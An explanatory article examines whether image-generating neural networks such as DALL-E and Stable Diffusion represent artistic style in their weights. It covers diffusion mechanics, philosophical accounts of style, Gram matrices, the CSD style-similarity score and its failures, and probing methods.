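# Do image-generating neural networks represent artistic style in their weights?

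## How image generators make a picture, and the argument that they know styles

An image generator is a computer program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a new picture. It uses neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, the weights, are set by training on very large numbers of captioned pictures. A prompt can name a style as well as a subject. Prompts for a capybara as a woodcut, as a watercolour and as a Van Gogh produce three recognisably different pictures. Many people take this as a sign that the network has learned what each style is. They may be right, but the inference takes several steps, some of which depend on how the generator works.

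### DALL-E: a picture as a string of tokens

OpenAI announced DALL-E in January 2021. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*. They built it from a transformer, the kind of network that also produces text in a chatbot. It had 12 billion weights, which take up about 24 gigabytes of memory, and they trained it on 250 million pairs of pictures and captions from the internet.

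A transformer works on tokens, which are items from a fixed list. Text tokens are mostly fragments of words. To turn pictures into tokens too, Ramesh and colleagues first trained a separate network to compress a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each holding one of 8,192 possible codes. Each code is one image token, so a picture becomes 1,024 tokens. The caption goes in front and adds up to 256 text tokens, so a captioned picture is a single string of at most 1,280 tokens.

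The network was trained to predict the next token. Given the string so far, it computes a probability for every token that could follow, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did follow. To make a new picture, the program feeds in a caption and no image tokens. The network computes probabilities for the first cell, and the program draws a code at random according to them, adds it to the string and moves on to the next cell. After 1,024 rounds the grid is full, and the decoding half of the compression network turns it into pixels. Because the draws are random, one caption can yield many different pictures.

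In its launch post, *DALL·E*, OpenAI varied the style, setting and time of day for the caption "a painting of a capybara sitting on a field at sunrise", and pointed out that a plausible picture may need a shadow that isn't in the caption. The post also reports that the model mixed up colours and objects as captions included more objects, and that it had some control over viewpoint and three-dimensional rendering.

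### Diffusion: a picture out of noise

DALL-E 2, which reached the public in 2022, and its open competitor Stable Diffusion both use diffusion. A diffusion model works on the whole picture at once, in many passes, each of which removes some noise. In Stanford HAI's *What DALL-E Reveals About Human Creativity* (2023), the neuroscientist Surya Ganguli traces the idea to his 2015 work at Stanford with Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, in which they trained a network to reverse a process that turns data into noise.

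Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe a simple form. Take a training picture $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is a step number between 1 and 1,000, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is a number that falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises. At step 1 the picture is practically intact. At step 1,000, on the schedule that Ho and colleagues chose, the picture enters the mixture with a factor of about 0.006, so hardly any of it is left. The network receives the mixture and the step number and computes a guess $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ at the noise, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Training adjusts the weights to make the squared error small, on average over pictures, steps and draws of noise:

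$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2\,\right]$$

The picture can be worked out from the mixture and the noise, so a network that is given the mixture and guesses the noise is also guessing the picture. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) shows this by rewriting the true and predicted noise in terms of the true and predicted clean image. Suppose $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.25, a pixel's true value is 0.8 and its noise is −0.4. The mixture is then 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.866 × 0.4, or about 0.054. If the network guesses −0.3 for the noise, its implied guess for the clean pixel is (0.054 + 0.866 × 0.3) / 0.5, or about 0.63. To bring that guess closer to 0.8, training has to give the network weights that reflect what pictures tend to look like.

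Generation starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise, and the program subtracts a small share of it, adds a little fresh noise and feeds the result back in. After 1,000 steps, a picture remains. The network uses the same weights at every step and receives the step number as part of its input. Early on, the input contains almost no information about the picture, so the broad layout has to come from the weights and from chance.

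The networks of Ho and colleagues took no prompt, and one trained on photographs of bedrooms produced pictures of bedrooms. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) added the two parts that turned the method into Stable Diffusion.

Most of the bits in a digital picture describe detail too fine for anyone to notice, and a diffusion model that works on pixels uses a great deal of computation on that detail. Rombach and colleagues therefore trained an autoencoder, made up of an encoder, which compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, and a decoder, which restores it. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. Noise is then added and removed in this compressed form, called the latent space, and the decoder produces pixels only at the end.

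The other is a way to let words steer the denoising. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token, and cross-attention layers at several depths of the denoising network bring those vectors in. In each such layer the computation is

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V=W_V\,\tau(y)$$

where $\tau(y)$ is the encoded prompt, $\varphi(z_t)$ is the network's current state for the noisy grid, and $d$ is the length of the vectors that the layer compares. Every location in the picture gets a query (a row of $Q$), and every token of the prompt gets a key and a value (rows of $K$ and $V$). The layer multiplies queries with keys to see how well they match, and the softmax function turns the matches into shares that add up to one. Each location then receives an average of the values, weighted by its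 shares. With invented numbers: a spot where an animal is taking shape might draw 70 per cent of its average from "capybara", 20 per cent from "Gogh" and the rest from the small words, while a patch of sky might draw mostly on "Gogh".

### One prompt, three kinds of numbers

That formula helps separate three things that people tend to confuse when they talk loosely about what a model "contains". An example is the prompt "a capybara in the style of Van Gogh".

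The weights are the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, along with all the other constants of the networks. They are set during training, and generation does not change them. The same weights are used for the capybara and for a lighthouse in the style of Hokusai, and they remain unchanged when the computer is switched off.

The embedding $\tau(y)$ is the list of vectors that the text encoder computes from the prompt. Replacing "Van Gogh" with "Hokusai" in the prompt changes the embedding, but generating a second picture from the same prompt does not.

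Activations are everything the networks compute along the way, such as $\varphi(z_t)$, the queries and the shares. These differ from one denoising step to the next, and from one starting noise to another. (Strictly speaking the embedding is an activation too, the last one that the text encoder computes. It gets its own name because the program keeps it and uses it at every step.)

All the weights in a layer are used whenever that layer runs, whatever the prompt, so we should not expect Van Gogh's style to be stored in them like a file that the program opens only on request. If the style is in the weights at all, it is there as a disposition to produce activations that lead to thick, curling strokes when given some embeddings and not others.

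### The argument

With the machinery in place, the popular inference can take a form that is precise enough to test.

1. The model makes new pictures of arbitrary subjects in a named style.
2. It could not do so without information about the style that is separable from particular pictures.
3. At generation it has only the prompt, random noise and its weights, so that information is in the weights.
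4. Separable information that is used in this way is a representation of the style.

If all four hold, the weights contain a representation of the style.

Examples of the first premise are easy to find. Stanford HAI asked DALL-E for a baboon in a dinghy in the style of Georges Seurat and got a picture of the animal afloat on a sea of coloured dots. A single example is weak evidence, though, because the training set contains hundreds of millions of pictures and an outsider can rarely be sure that none of them was similar. People are more impressed by the range of pictures a generator can make. A thousand subjects and five hundred styles make half a million combinations, and it is hard to believe that the training set contained more than a small fraction of them.

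The same arithmetic supports the second premise. A network that handled subjects and styles separately would need to learn 1,500 things, while one that learned each pairing by itself would need to learn half a million. This difference is only suggestive, because a network could also get by with some patchwork of methods that neither stores finished pictures nor cleanly separates style from subject. Only evidence from real networks can settle which of these they do. The fourth premise is partly a matter of definition, because it depends on what "used in this way" has to mean for something to count as a representation.

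### Gwern Branwen's statement of the case

The independent writer Gwern Branwen gave an early and unusually plain statement of the view that image generators represent style. His *Can DALL·E Create New Styles?* (2022) is mainly about whether the model can invent styles, but he also says he is "pretty sure" that it "knows styles as styles" and has not merely blended together the things, colours and forms that tend to appear in them.

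One of his reasons is that DALL-E places random objects in arbitrary styles so smoothly (his examples include a Mughal space rocket) that memorising pictures seems a poor explanation. This combines premises 1 and 2. Another is that large models pick up very general qualities. A language model can be more or less rude or accurate on request, and an image model responds to "award-winning", "trending on Artstation" or "drawn by an amateur". None of these phrases names an object or a colour, which makes it more believable that "Impressionism" works at the same level of generality.

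Style transfer, an older technique that repaints a photograph in the manner of a given painting, gives another reason to think that networks represent style. It can use VGG, a network trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a collection of photographs with almost no art in it. Branwen writes that VGG was never trained on *The Starry Night*, and perhaps never on any painting, but can still be used to produce a fairly convincing imitation. This is a good argument that style is a general sort of visual information, which a network can learn without being trained specifically on art. It is a much weaker argument that the weights contain particular styles, and if anything it suggests that they don't, because the user supplies *The Starry Night* as an input. Whatever is particular to that painting comes from the input and is represented in the activations, while the weights provide only general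 features of texture and colour.

Branwen places the knowledge of style in the model's latent space, the space of vectors into which it encodes prompts and images, and doesn't explicitly place it in the weights. A style would be a region or direction in that space that one could find and adjust. This is compatible with saying that the knowledge is in the weights, since they determine what each point in the space leads to. But the two descriptions suggest different experiments, one altering the vectors and the other altering the weights.

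He could carry out neither on DALL-E 2, because OpenAI offered the model only through an interface that gave no access to the vectors. He bases his confidence on outputs, analogies with language models and what researchers had done with other image networks. He concedes that DALL-E 2's variations feature mixed up the content, style and details of an image, so a user who liked a nameless style could not extract it and apply it to something else. Branwen blames the interface for this. He may well be right, but users would see the same results from a model that had never separated the style. The concession also shows how much the argument depends on names. Premise 1 is about a *named* style because the captions in the training pairs supply names, and there is little support for extending it to styles without one.

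### Whose weights?

Premise 3 relies on elimination. The random noise can't be the source of Van Gogh's style, because the program generates the noise without regard to the prompt. The prompt supplies only his name, which doesn't describe his brushstrokes. The style must therefore come from the weights. But this reasoning assumes that "the model" is a single network with one set of weights and no other inputs, which was never quite true and is now often far from true.

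Even the first DALL-E used three networks. The transformer chose the tokens, and the compression network turned them into pixels. A third network, CLIP, which scores how well a picture fits a caption, then ranked 512 candidates, and the paper shows the best of them. Choosing one picture out of 512 conveys at most nine bits of information, far too little to specify how Van Gogh painted. But it is enough to hide a high rate of failure, and OpenAI wrote that the ranking "can have a dramatic impact on sample quality". So the selection barely affects premise 3, and it makes the evidence for premise 1 look stronger than the transformer's unranked pictures would.

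Stable Diffusion's weights are divided further, among a denoising network, a text encoder and a decoder. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the denoising network, a U-Net, has about 860 million weights, and the text encoder has another 123 million. The encoder comes from CLIP, which learned to match captions with pictures before Stable Diffusion existed. The link between the words "Van Gogh" and a certain look might lie mostly in the encoder, mostly in the U-Net, or in how the two work together. The later model described in *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) has a second text encoder and a U-Net three times the size. The decoder's weights matter for fine texture. Ramesh and colleagues remark that their compression network sometimes lost the texture of a cat's fur, and such a network could presumably lose brushwork too.

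In these cases, the information is still inside the system, even if it isn't all in one network. Current commercial products raise a different problem because they also take in information from outside the system.

OpenAI stopped offering DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 to developers on 12 May 2026, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models. It also set shutdown dates for several of their successors, 23 October 2026 for gpt-image-1 and 1 December for gpt-image-1.5 and gpt-image-1-mini. The newest models in service are GPT-Image-2.6 Flare, which is smaller and faster, and GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst, which is for detailed work. OpenAI released both on 4 November 2026 with *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), which puts the company's output at 4 billion pictures a week. These models may not be diffusion models. When OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, it returned to predicting tokens one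 after another, according to the Prompt Engineering Guide's *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide*.

When a user types "a capybara in the style of Van Gogh" into a product of this kind, the image model may receive a different prompt. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, a language model automatically revises the request first. In the guide's example, a request for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf gains the phrase "depicted in a warm, heartwarming style". A language model could similarly expand "Van Gogh" into thick swirling strokes, cobalt blue and strong yellow. An image model that had no link between the painter's name and his style could then still produce a passable imitation, as long as it could handle strokes and colours. The information about Van Gogh would be in the language model's weights, not the image model's. Developers can check for this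 because OpenAI returns the revised prompt along with the picture.

Search is harder to inspect. ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has a thinking mode that uses reasoning, tools and live web search in image generation, according to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026). A system that can look up an obscure illustrator while it works does not need information about that illustrator in any of its weights. The card does not specify whether search results reach the image model as text, pictures or both.

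Users can also supply pictures. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises better work from reference photographs and a tool for drawing a sketch as a guide. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* shows how to supply a piece of pixel art and ask for a man on a motorcycle in the same style. The user doesn't have to name the style, which may be new to the model. This resembles the case of VGG and *The Starry Night*. A system that can take the style from one picture and leave the subject behind supports premise 2 better than many pictures of capybaras in Van Gogh's style would. But this ability doesn't support premise 3, because the information about the style came from the input.

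Premise 3 is still defensible in a narrower form. If the prompt names the style without describing it, no other model rewrites the prompt, and the system receives no pictures or search results, then whatever turns the name into a look must be in the combined weights of the networks that process the prompt and the picture. An experimenter can meet these conditions with an open model such as Stable Diffusion, whose parts anyone can run and alter one at a time. A user generally can't meet them with a product like ChatGPT, so a good picture of a capybara in Van Gogh's style from ChatGPT is weak evidence about the weights of any one network.

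## What an artistic style is and how it is measured

People use the word "style" for several different things, although the argument that image generators represent styles assumes that it refers to something definite. McMahon (2003), writing in *The Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism*, lists five: a period, such as the High Renaissance; a movement, such as Futurism; a stage in one artist's career; an artist's point of view; and a set of formal characteristics that cuts across periods, movements and careers. A network could hold information about one of these and none about the others. Anyone who measures style also has to choose one, and often does so implicitly by choosing a formula.

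### Four accounts of style

The simplest account treats a style as a look that a group of works shares. *Artistic Style as the Expression of Ideals* (Hopkins and Riggle, 2021) calls this general style and gives Impressionism and minimalism as examples. A work is in a general style if it has a suitable collection of artistic properties. The art historian Heinrich Wölfflin described two such collections when he contrasted the High Renaissance with the Baroque. *Art, Style and Genre in*, an encyclopedia entry by Davies (2005), explains that Wölfflin called painting linear if it sets out forms by their outlines, and painterly if the forms emerge from an interplay between masses. A network that tracked style in this sense would have to respond to visible properties like these, and would not need names, dates or biographies.

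The philosopher Richard Wollheim distinguished general styles from the style of an individual painter. According to Davies, he regarded general styles as tools that historians use to sort works, but thought that an individual style helps explain why a painter's works look as they do. In his view, an individual style consists of the painter's dispositions to use certain pictorial resources in a rule-like way, and these dispositions are real features of the painter's psychology. Robinson (1998), in *Artistic style*, adds that Wollheim also had motor habits and motor memory in mind.

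Hopkins and Riggle keep the link to psychology but replace habits with artists' ideals for their work. They imagine a pupil of El Greco who has learned by rote to paint clouds exactly as the master did. El Greco's turbulent clouds express his ideal of an art of exaggeration, while the pupil's express nothing beyond his training. So the clouds are part of El Greco's style but not the pupil's, even though they look identical.

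To represent an individual style, a network would need information about what produced the pictures. It receives only the pictures and their captions, but pictures contain evidence of how they were made. A network could in principle learn the rule by which Van Gogh turned a subject into brushstrokes, and it would need something like that rule to paint a subject he never painted, such as a capybara, in his manner. It couldn't learn from the pixels whether the rule came from an ideal or from rote learning.

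Goodman (1975), in *The Status of Style*, defined style without referring to the artist's mind. He counted a feature of a work as stylistic only if it both helps to place the work with an author, period, region or school and is part of what the work says, expresses or exemplifies. To exemplify a property is to have it and also refer to it. A tailor's swatch, for example, exemplifies the colour and texture of a cloth but not its own size. The chemistry of a pigment or a signature in the corner can identify a painter, but neither is stylistic because neither is part of what the picture says, expresses or exemplifies. Goodman also considers a novelist who unusually often begins the second word of his sentences with a consonant. That habit wouldn't be part of his style even if it identified him perfectly.

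Goodman's definition of style includes some subject matter. If one historian of the Renaissance writes about battles and another writes about the arts, they differ in style, however similar their prose is. Goodman rejects the definition many people would expect, that style is whatever remains once the subject is removed.

Goodman also writes that the test of whether we have grasped a style is how surely and sensitively we sort works. A network can learn to sort paintings accurately without learning any style in his sense, because it can rely on their signatures, cracks in the varnish or the way a particular museum photographs its collection.

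Gwern Branwen argued in 2022 that DALL-E 2 knows "styles as styles", but his *Style-Aware Generative Models* (2026) sets a much stricter standard. He grants that generators can make striking pictures in almost any named style, but argues that a style is a package of images, techniques, names, rivalries and institutions that groups of people took up at a particular time. A network that tracked styles in this sense would have to represent who came before whom and who was reacting to what. Branwen proposes training embeddings on dates, so that works are placed close together or far apart according to when they were made, even if they look alike. He warns against inferring influence from resemblance. If two people independently drew the *Mona Lisa* as a character from *The Simpsons*, anyone relying on a similarity measure would wrongly conclude that one had copied the other. Robinson makes the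 related point that what a style expresses depends on where it occurs in the history of style.

These accounts disagree about a perfect forgery. Suppose someone paints a new picture that no expert could tell from a Corot. If a style is a look, the forgery is in Corot's style. Goodman can agree, since he allows that one author's work may be in the style of another. Robinson describes a view, associated with the philosopher Arthur Danto, on which a forgery cannot have style because it is a deliberate imitation and doesn't express the forger's self. On Branwen's account, the forgery would presumably count as a late descendant of Corot's work, with a different place in history. The picture alone contains no basis for either of these last two classifications, so they could not be derived by a network that received only the picture.

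Having a style is different from representing one. An art historian who can't paint may still have an excellent grasp of Van Gogh's style. On Danto's view, no picture that a generator makes "in the style of Van Gogh" has style, however good it is, because every such picture is an imitation. But that doesn't settle whether the generator represents Van Gogh's style. Hopkins and Riggle leave open whether a computer could have a style of its own, and the argument about weights doesn't need an answer.

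Artists who changed their manner cause the opposite difficulty, because one author has several looks. If a style is a look, Picasso had several styles. Goodman's definition gives the same result, because the features that separate early from late Corot are as stylistic as those that separate Corot from other painters. On Wollheim's account, whether a painter has more than one style depends on whether his dispositions changed along with the results. Hopkins and Riggle ask separately what puts a work in a style and what makes a style a particular artist's, which allows an artist to have more than one. On Branwen's account, the change is part of the history to represent, since the later manner may be a response to the earlier one. The caption "Picasso" alone doesn't distinguish between his manners. A generator trained on such captions might learn several looks and pick one at random, or it might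 learn a mixture that matches nothing he painted.

### Gram matrices

Measuring style by computer requires a numerical measure in place of these accounts. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) proposed the best-known one in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, and it became the basis of style transfer.

They started from a convolutional network that had learned to recognise objects. The network slides many small filters across a picture. Each filter responds to one kind of pattern, such as a diagonal stroke or a patch of yellow, and its responses at all positions form a channel. $F_{im}$ denotes the response of channel $i$ at position $m$. The full table of responses records where each pattern occurs, which is more than a measure of style needs, because two paintings in the same style have their strokes in different places.

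One remedy would be to add up each channel over all positions. The totals would show how much diagonal stroke and how much yellow the picture contains, but not whether the strokes are the yellow parts. To keep that information, multiply the responses of two channels at each position before adding:

$$G_{ij}=\sum_m F_{im}F_{jm}$$

The product is large only where both channels respond strongly, so $G_{ij}$ measures how much the two patterns occur together. The table of all these sums is the Gram matrix.

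Take a picture with four pixels and two channels, one for diagonal strokes and one for yellow, with the invented responses $F_1=(1,0,2,1)$ and $F_2=(2,0,1,0)$. Then

$$G_{11}=1+0+4+1=6,\qquad G_{22}=4+0+1+0=5,\qquad G_{12}=G_{21}=2+0+2+0=4$$

Shuffling the positions into the order third, first, fourth, second changes the channels to $(2,1,1,0)$ and $(1,2,0,0)$, and $G_{12}$ is $2+2+0+0$, which is still 4. The shuffle only changes the order in which the program adds the terms, which doesn't affect the sum. In matrix form, $G=FF^T$. If $P$ is the matrix that reorders the positions, the new Gram matrix is $(FP)(FP)^T=FPP^TF^T=FF^T$, because $PP^T$ reorders the positions and then puts them back.

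This works only if both channels move together. If only the yellow responses change to $(0,2,0,1)$, $G_{12}$ falls from 4 to 1, because most of the yellow is no longer on the strokes.

So a Gram matrix records which patterns occur together but discards where they occur. These locations are positions in a network layer, and in deeper layers each position covers a patch of many pixels. The matrix can therefore preserve the shape of a brushstroke within a patch, although it loses the arrangement of the patches.

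Style transfer leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts the pixels of a new picture $x$. Evans (2019), in *Sensory Optimization*, states the goal as

$$x^{*}=\underset{x}{\mathrm{argmin}}\,\big(\alpha L_c(x,x_c)+\beta L_s(x,x_s)\big)$$

Here $L_s$ is the difference between the Gram matrices of $x$ and those of a painting $x_s$, at several layers. $L_c$ is the difference between the activations of $x$ and those of a photograph $x_c$ at one of the later layers. Because $L_c$ compares activations position by position, it keeps objects such as a dog or a house in place while $L_s$ moves the texture towards the painting's. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the relative weights of the two terms.

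Like VGG in Branwen's argument, this network never learned to recognise art. Evans points out that "style" here mostly means colours, textures and brushstrokes, which is less than what art historians study. A Gram matrix would capture little of Corot's preference for cloudy days, which Hopkins and Riggle count as part of his style.

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge found it fascinating that a network trained to recognise objects learns representations that allow content to be separated from style. This separation can be computed from the network's activations, but it was the researchers who did it. They multiplied pairs of channels, summed the products to form a Gram matrix, and called the result style. The network itself labels objects without calculating this matrix.

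*Neural Style Representations and the Large-Scale Classification of Artistic Style* (2016) reports that Gram matrices are competitive for classifying artworks by style, but that a network fine-tuned for the task does better. It concludes that the art-historical definition of style is "not quite what is captured" by Gram matrices.

Texture may be a fairer test than art history. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) used 5,640 pictures of textures that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as "blotchy" and "woven". They computed Gram matrices from 13 object-recognition networks, used a clustering program to divide the pictures into 47 groups by the similarity of those matrices, and measured how much information the groups gave about the human classes. A perfect match would give about 5.5 bits, and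 the best result was about 2.7. Some of the loss may come from the clustering, which can discard information that the matrices contain.

They also tested whether networks that better resemble the visual system of humans and monkeys, as measured by a set of benchmarks called Brain-Score, come closer to human judgements of texture. They found no sign of this, as the correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.04 and none was statistically significant. With only 13 networks, a correlation had to be about 0.55 or more to be significant, so they could have missed a modest link. Still, the result gives reason not to assume that a network that recognises objects in a somewhat brain-like way also groups textures as people do.

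### Classifiers and the CSD score

Another approach is to give a network examples of styles and let training find the features. In 2018 Ahmed Elgammal and colleagues reported that networks trained to classify paintings by style had ordered them by date without being given the dates. A likely reason is that styles close together in history tend to look alike, so arranging paintings by appearance also partly arranges them by date. This suggests that some of what Branwen cares about is visible in pictures, but the ordering doesn't show who influenced whom, for the reason his *Simpsons* example illustrates. Dangeti, Gajula and colleagues, however, found a "profound divergence" between models' groupings and established art history in *Artistic Style and the Play of Neural Style Representations*.

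Researchers now very often use the CSD (Contrastive Style Descriptor) score to evaluate image generators. To build it, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, in *Investigating Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, started with 12 million captioned pictures from the web. They searched the captions for the names of artists, media and movements to use as tags, and removed near-duplicates. This left 511,921 pictures with 3,840 different tags. They then trained CLIP's image network further so that pictures with a tag in common would get similar embeddings.

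The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For two pictures $i$ and $j$ that share a tag, the training procedure lowers the quantity

$$-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is their similarity, $k$ runs over the other pictures in the batch, and $\tau$ is 0.1. Suppose a batch holds one picture that shares a tag with picture $i$ and two that don't, each with a similarity of 0.2. If the matching picture has a similarity of 0.3, the fraction is about 0.58. If training raises that to 0.8, the fraction is above 0.99 and there is little left to gain.

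Training also rewards the network for giving similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same picture. Networks that learn to recognise objects often train on blurred or recoloured copies, which teaches them to ignore features that matter for style. Somepalli and colleagues left out blurring and recolouring and used flips, rotations and resizing instead.

Somepalli and colleagues tested the resulting network on 80,096 artworks by 1,119 artists from the online collection WikiArt. For each query picture, they checked whether its nearest neighbour in a large database was by the same artist. This was true in 64.6 per cent of cases, against 0.09 per cent by chance and 25.9 per cent with Gram matrices. The comparison slightly understates how well Gram matrices can do, because they used only the last layer, while the 2016 classification study got its best results from the first three. CLIP's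 network reached 59.4 per cent without the extra training, so most of the ability was already present before it.

Matching pictures by artist is hard. In a small survey, 30 people without training in art tried to pick which of four pictures was by the same artist as a given picture, and they did worse than nearly all the networks. Many of the CSD network's mistakes are ones a person might make, such as confusing Monet with Alfred Sisley, or Picasso with Braque.

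The score measures style through attribution, much as Goodman's first condition does, but the training doesn't enforce his second condition. The test cases show other limits. A forgery that matches its original pixel for pixel gets the same embedding. Picasso's pictures from different decades share the tag "Picasso", so training pulls their embeddings together however different the pictures look. Somepalli and colleagues acknowledge that a definition based on attribution is "certainly not a golden truth".

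To apply the score to a generator, they averaged the embeddings of an artist's works into a prototype and compared generated pictures with it. After looking at results for 96 artists, they suggested that a score below 0.5 means the artist's style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. Other researchers rank methods by the average of such scores over many artists. Both practices assume that a high score for, say, Levitan is evidence of Levitan's style in particular.

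### Where the CSD score fails

Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, checked that assumption on authentic works, where the right answer is known. If the score can recognise an artist, the artist's works should be more similar to each other than to anyone else's. For artist $k$, let $w_k$ be the median similarity between pairs of the artist's own works. Let $c_k$ be the median similarity between those works and the works of another artist, taking whichever other artist gives the highest value. The discrimination gap is

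$$g_k=w_k-c_k$$

Works by Isaac Levitan, a nineteenth-century Russian landscape painter, have a median similarity of 0.289 to each other and 0.319 to works by his compatriot Ivan Shishkin. Levitan's gap is therefore −0.030, and a generated picture with a high score for Levitan might just as well be in Shishkin's style.

Frochte collected 1,645 works by 89 artists and found a negative gap for 20 of them. This proportion is more reliable than the identification of the individual artists, because with only 10 to 27 works per artist, the uncertainty interval lay wholly below zero for just three of the 20. The proportion also depends on the collection, since each added artist could be a close rival to another. When Frochte drew 89 artists with ten works each from three different collections, between 19 and 28 per cent had a negative gap.

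Part of the problem comes from how similarity is calculated. Goya's works in the collection have very similar embeddings, which lie close to the scattered embeddings of many other artists' works. Correcting for crowded regions of the embedding space helps in such cases. When Frochte compared each work with an artist's whole set of works, as evaluations do, the correction reduced the number of negative gaps from 12 to 4.

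Technique is another cause. Two works by the same artist have an average similarity of 0.496 if they share a technique and 0.366 if they don't, as with a watercolour and an oil painting. Of the 67 artists with enough paintings, 15 had a negative gap when Frochte used all their works, and 9 did when he used only their paintings.

Holding the subject fixed, however, made artists harder to tell apart. When Frochte restricted the WikiArt collection to portraits, the number of negative gaps among 99 artists rose from 10 to 17. The painters' choice of subject had been helping to distinguish them, as one would expect from Goodman's definition.

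Overlap between artists of the same tradition remained after every correction. Frochte suggests that the training causes it, since two painters tagged with the same movement count as a match. That can't be the whole explanation, because the problem also appears in three networks trained without style tags. If a style is a shared look, placing Levitan next to Shishkin is reasonable, so the overlap may not be a fault. It is an error only if the score is supposed to measure what was Levitan's own, such as his softer colour and looser handling.

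The same failure also occurs in generated pictures. Frochte chose four artists with a clearly positive gap and four with a negative one, and had four current generators make pictures from prompts giving the artist's name, the technique and a description of one of the artist's works. He then checked whether the intended artist ranked first among all 89.

| | Authentic works ranked first for the right artist | Generated pictures ranked first for the intended artist |
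|---|---|---|
| Four artists with a positive gap | 23 of 24 | 88 of 95 |
| Four artists with a negative gap | 2 of 24 | 1 of 92 |

Of the 24 pictures generated to imitate Levitan, 19 scored highest for Shishkin. But Levitan's own paintings usually fail to score as his too, so this result is not evidence about the generators. Without the column for authentic works, the generators would seem to have mastered one group of artists and learned nothing about the other.

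The 88 successes also need careful interpretation. Goya was one of the four artists with a positive gap, and his reference works in the collection are all etchings. Frochte reran the Goya prompts on three of the generators without the artist's name, asking only for an etching of the subject. All 18 pictures still counted as Goyas. But for Frans Hals, whose technique is common in the collection, removing the name cut the successes from 16 of 18 to 10 of 18.

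The CSD score is more reliable for comparing two generators on the same artist with the same reference works, because any peculiarity of that artist's score affects both. Even so, a generator could raise its score for Levitan merely by producing more typical Russian landscapes.

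## What it takes for a network to represent a concept

Measures of style such as the CSD score apply to pictures, but premise 4 of the argument is about the inside of the network. The premise is that separable information a network uses to produce a style represents that style. Machine learning researchers call almost any internal state of a network a representation, so in their sense of the word the premise would be trivially true. Yetman (2025) notes in *Representation in large language models* that the philosopher William Ramsey called a similar habit in theories of the mind an "utterly vacuous outlook".

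Philosophers of cognitive science usually want the word "representation" to explain something. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) says a rat gets back to its food because it correctly represents the food's location. If the rat gets lost, misrepresentation can explain why. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned this idea into tests for neural networks. She asks whether a network's states carry information about a property, whether the network uses that information, and whether a state can misrepresent the property. Yetman rejects the misrepresentation criterion and puts more weight on whether a single resource serves many different purposes. Harding offers her criteria as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition, so a network that fails one of them might still represent something.

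### Can the information be read out?

Suppose a researcher generates many pictures, half from prompts that name Van Gogh and half from prompts that name Hokusai, and records the activations $h$ in one layer. She then trains a probe, a small classifier, to work out the painter $Z$ from the activations, and tests it on pictures she kept out of its training. Harding measures information by how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the painter:

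$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h)\;\geq\;H(Z)-L$$

$H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ before the activations are known, $H(Z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward, and $L$ is the probe's average cross-entropy on the test data. With two equally common painters, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. If $L$ is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the painter. A better probe might extract more, so one probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is missing.

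A probe's success can also be misleading. A finished picture contains plenty of information about its style, and a powerful classifier can learn to extract it from the pixels. A powerful probe could likewise extract it from the activations of a network that had done nothing to sort pictures by style.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to check whether a probe is memorising its answers. They studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, and trained probes to read the word's part of speech from the vector. They then created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "run" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can do well on this task only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang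 define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so it could have learned much of the sorting by grammar itself. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo had already sorted words that way.

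The same check would work for style. Suppose a probe separates the activations for 200 painters into Impressionists and others. In the control task, a coin toss would decide each painter's label. If the probe learned these random labels nearly as well, its success with Impressionism might show only that the activations distinguish one painter from another.

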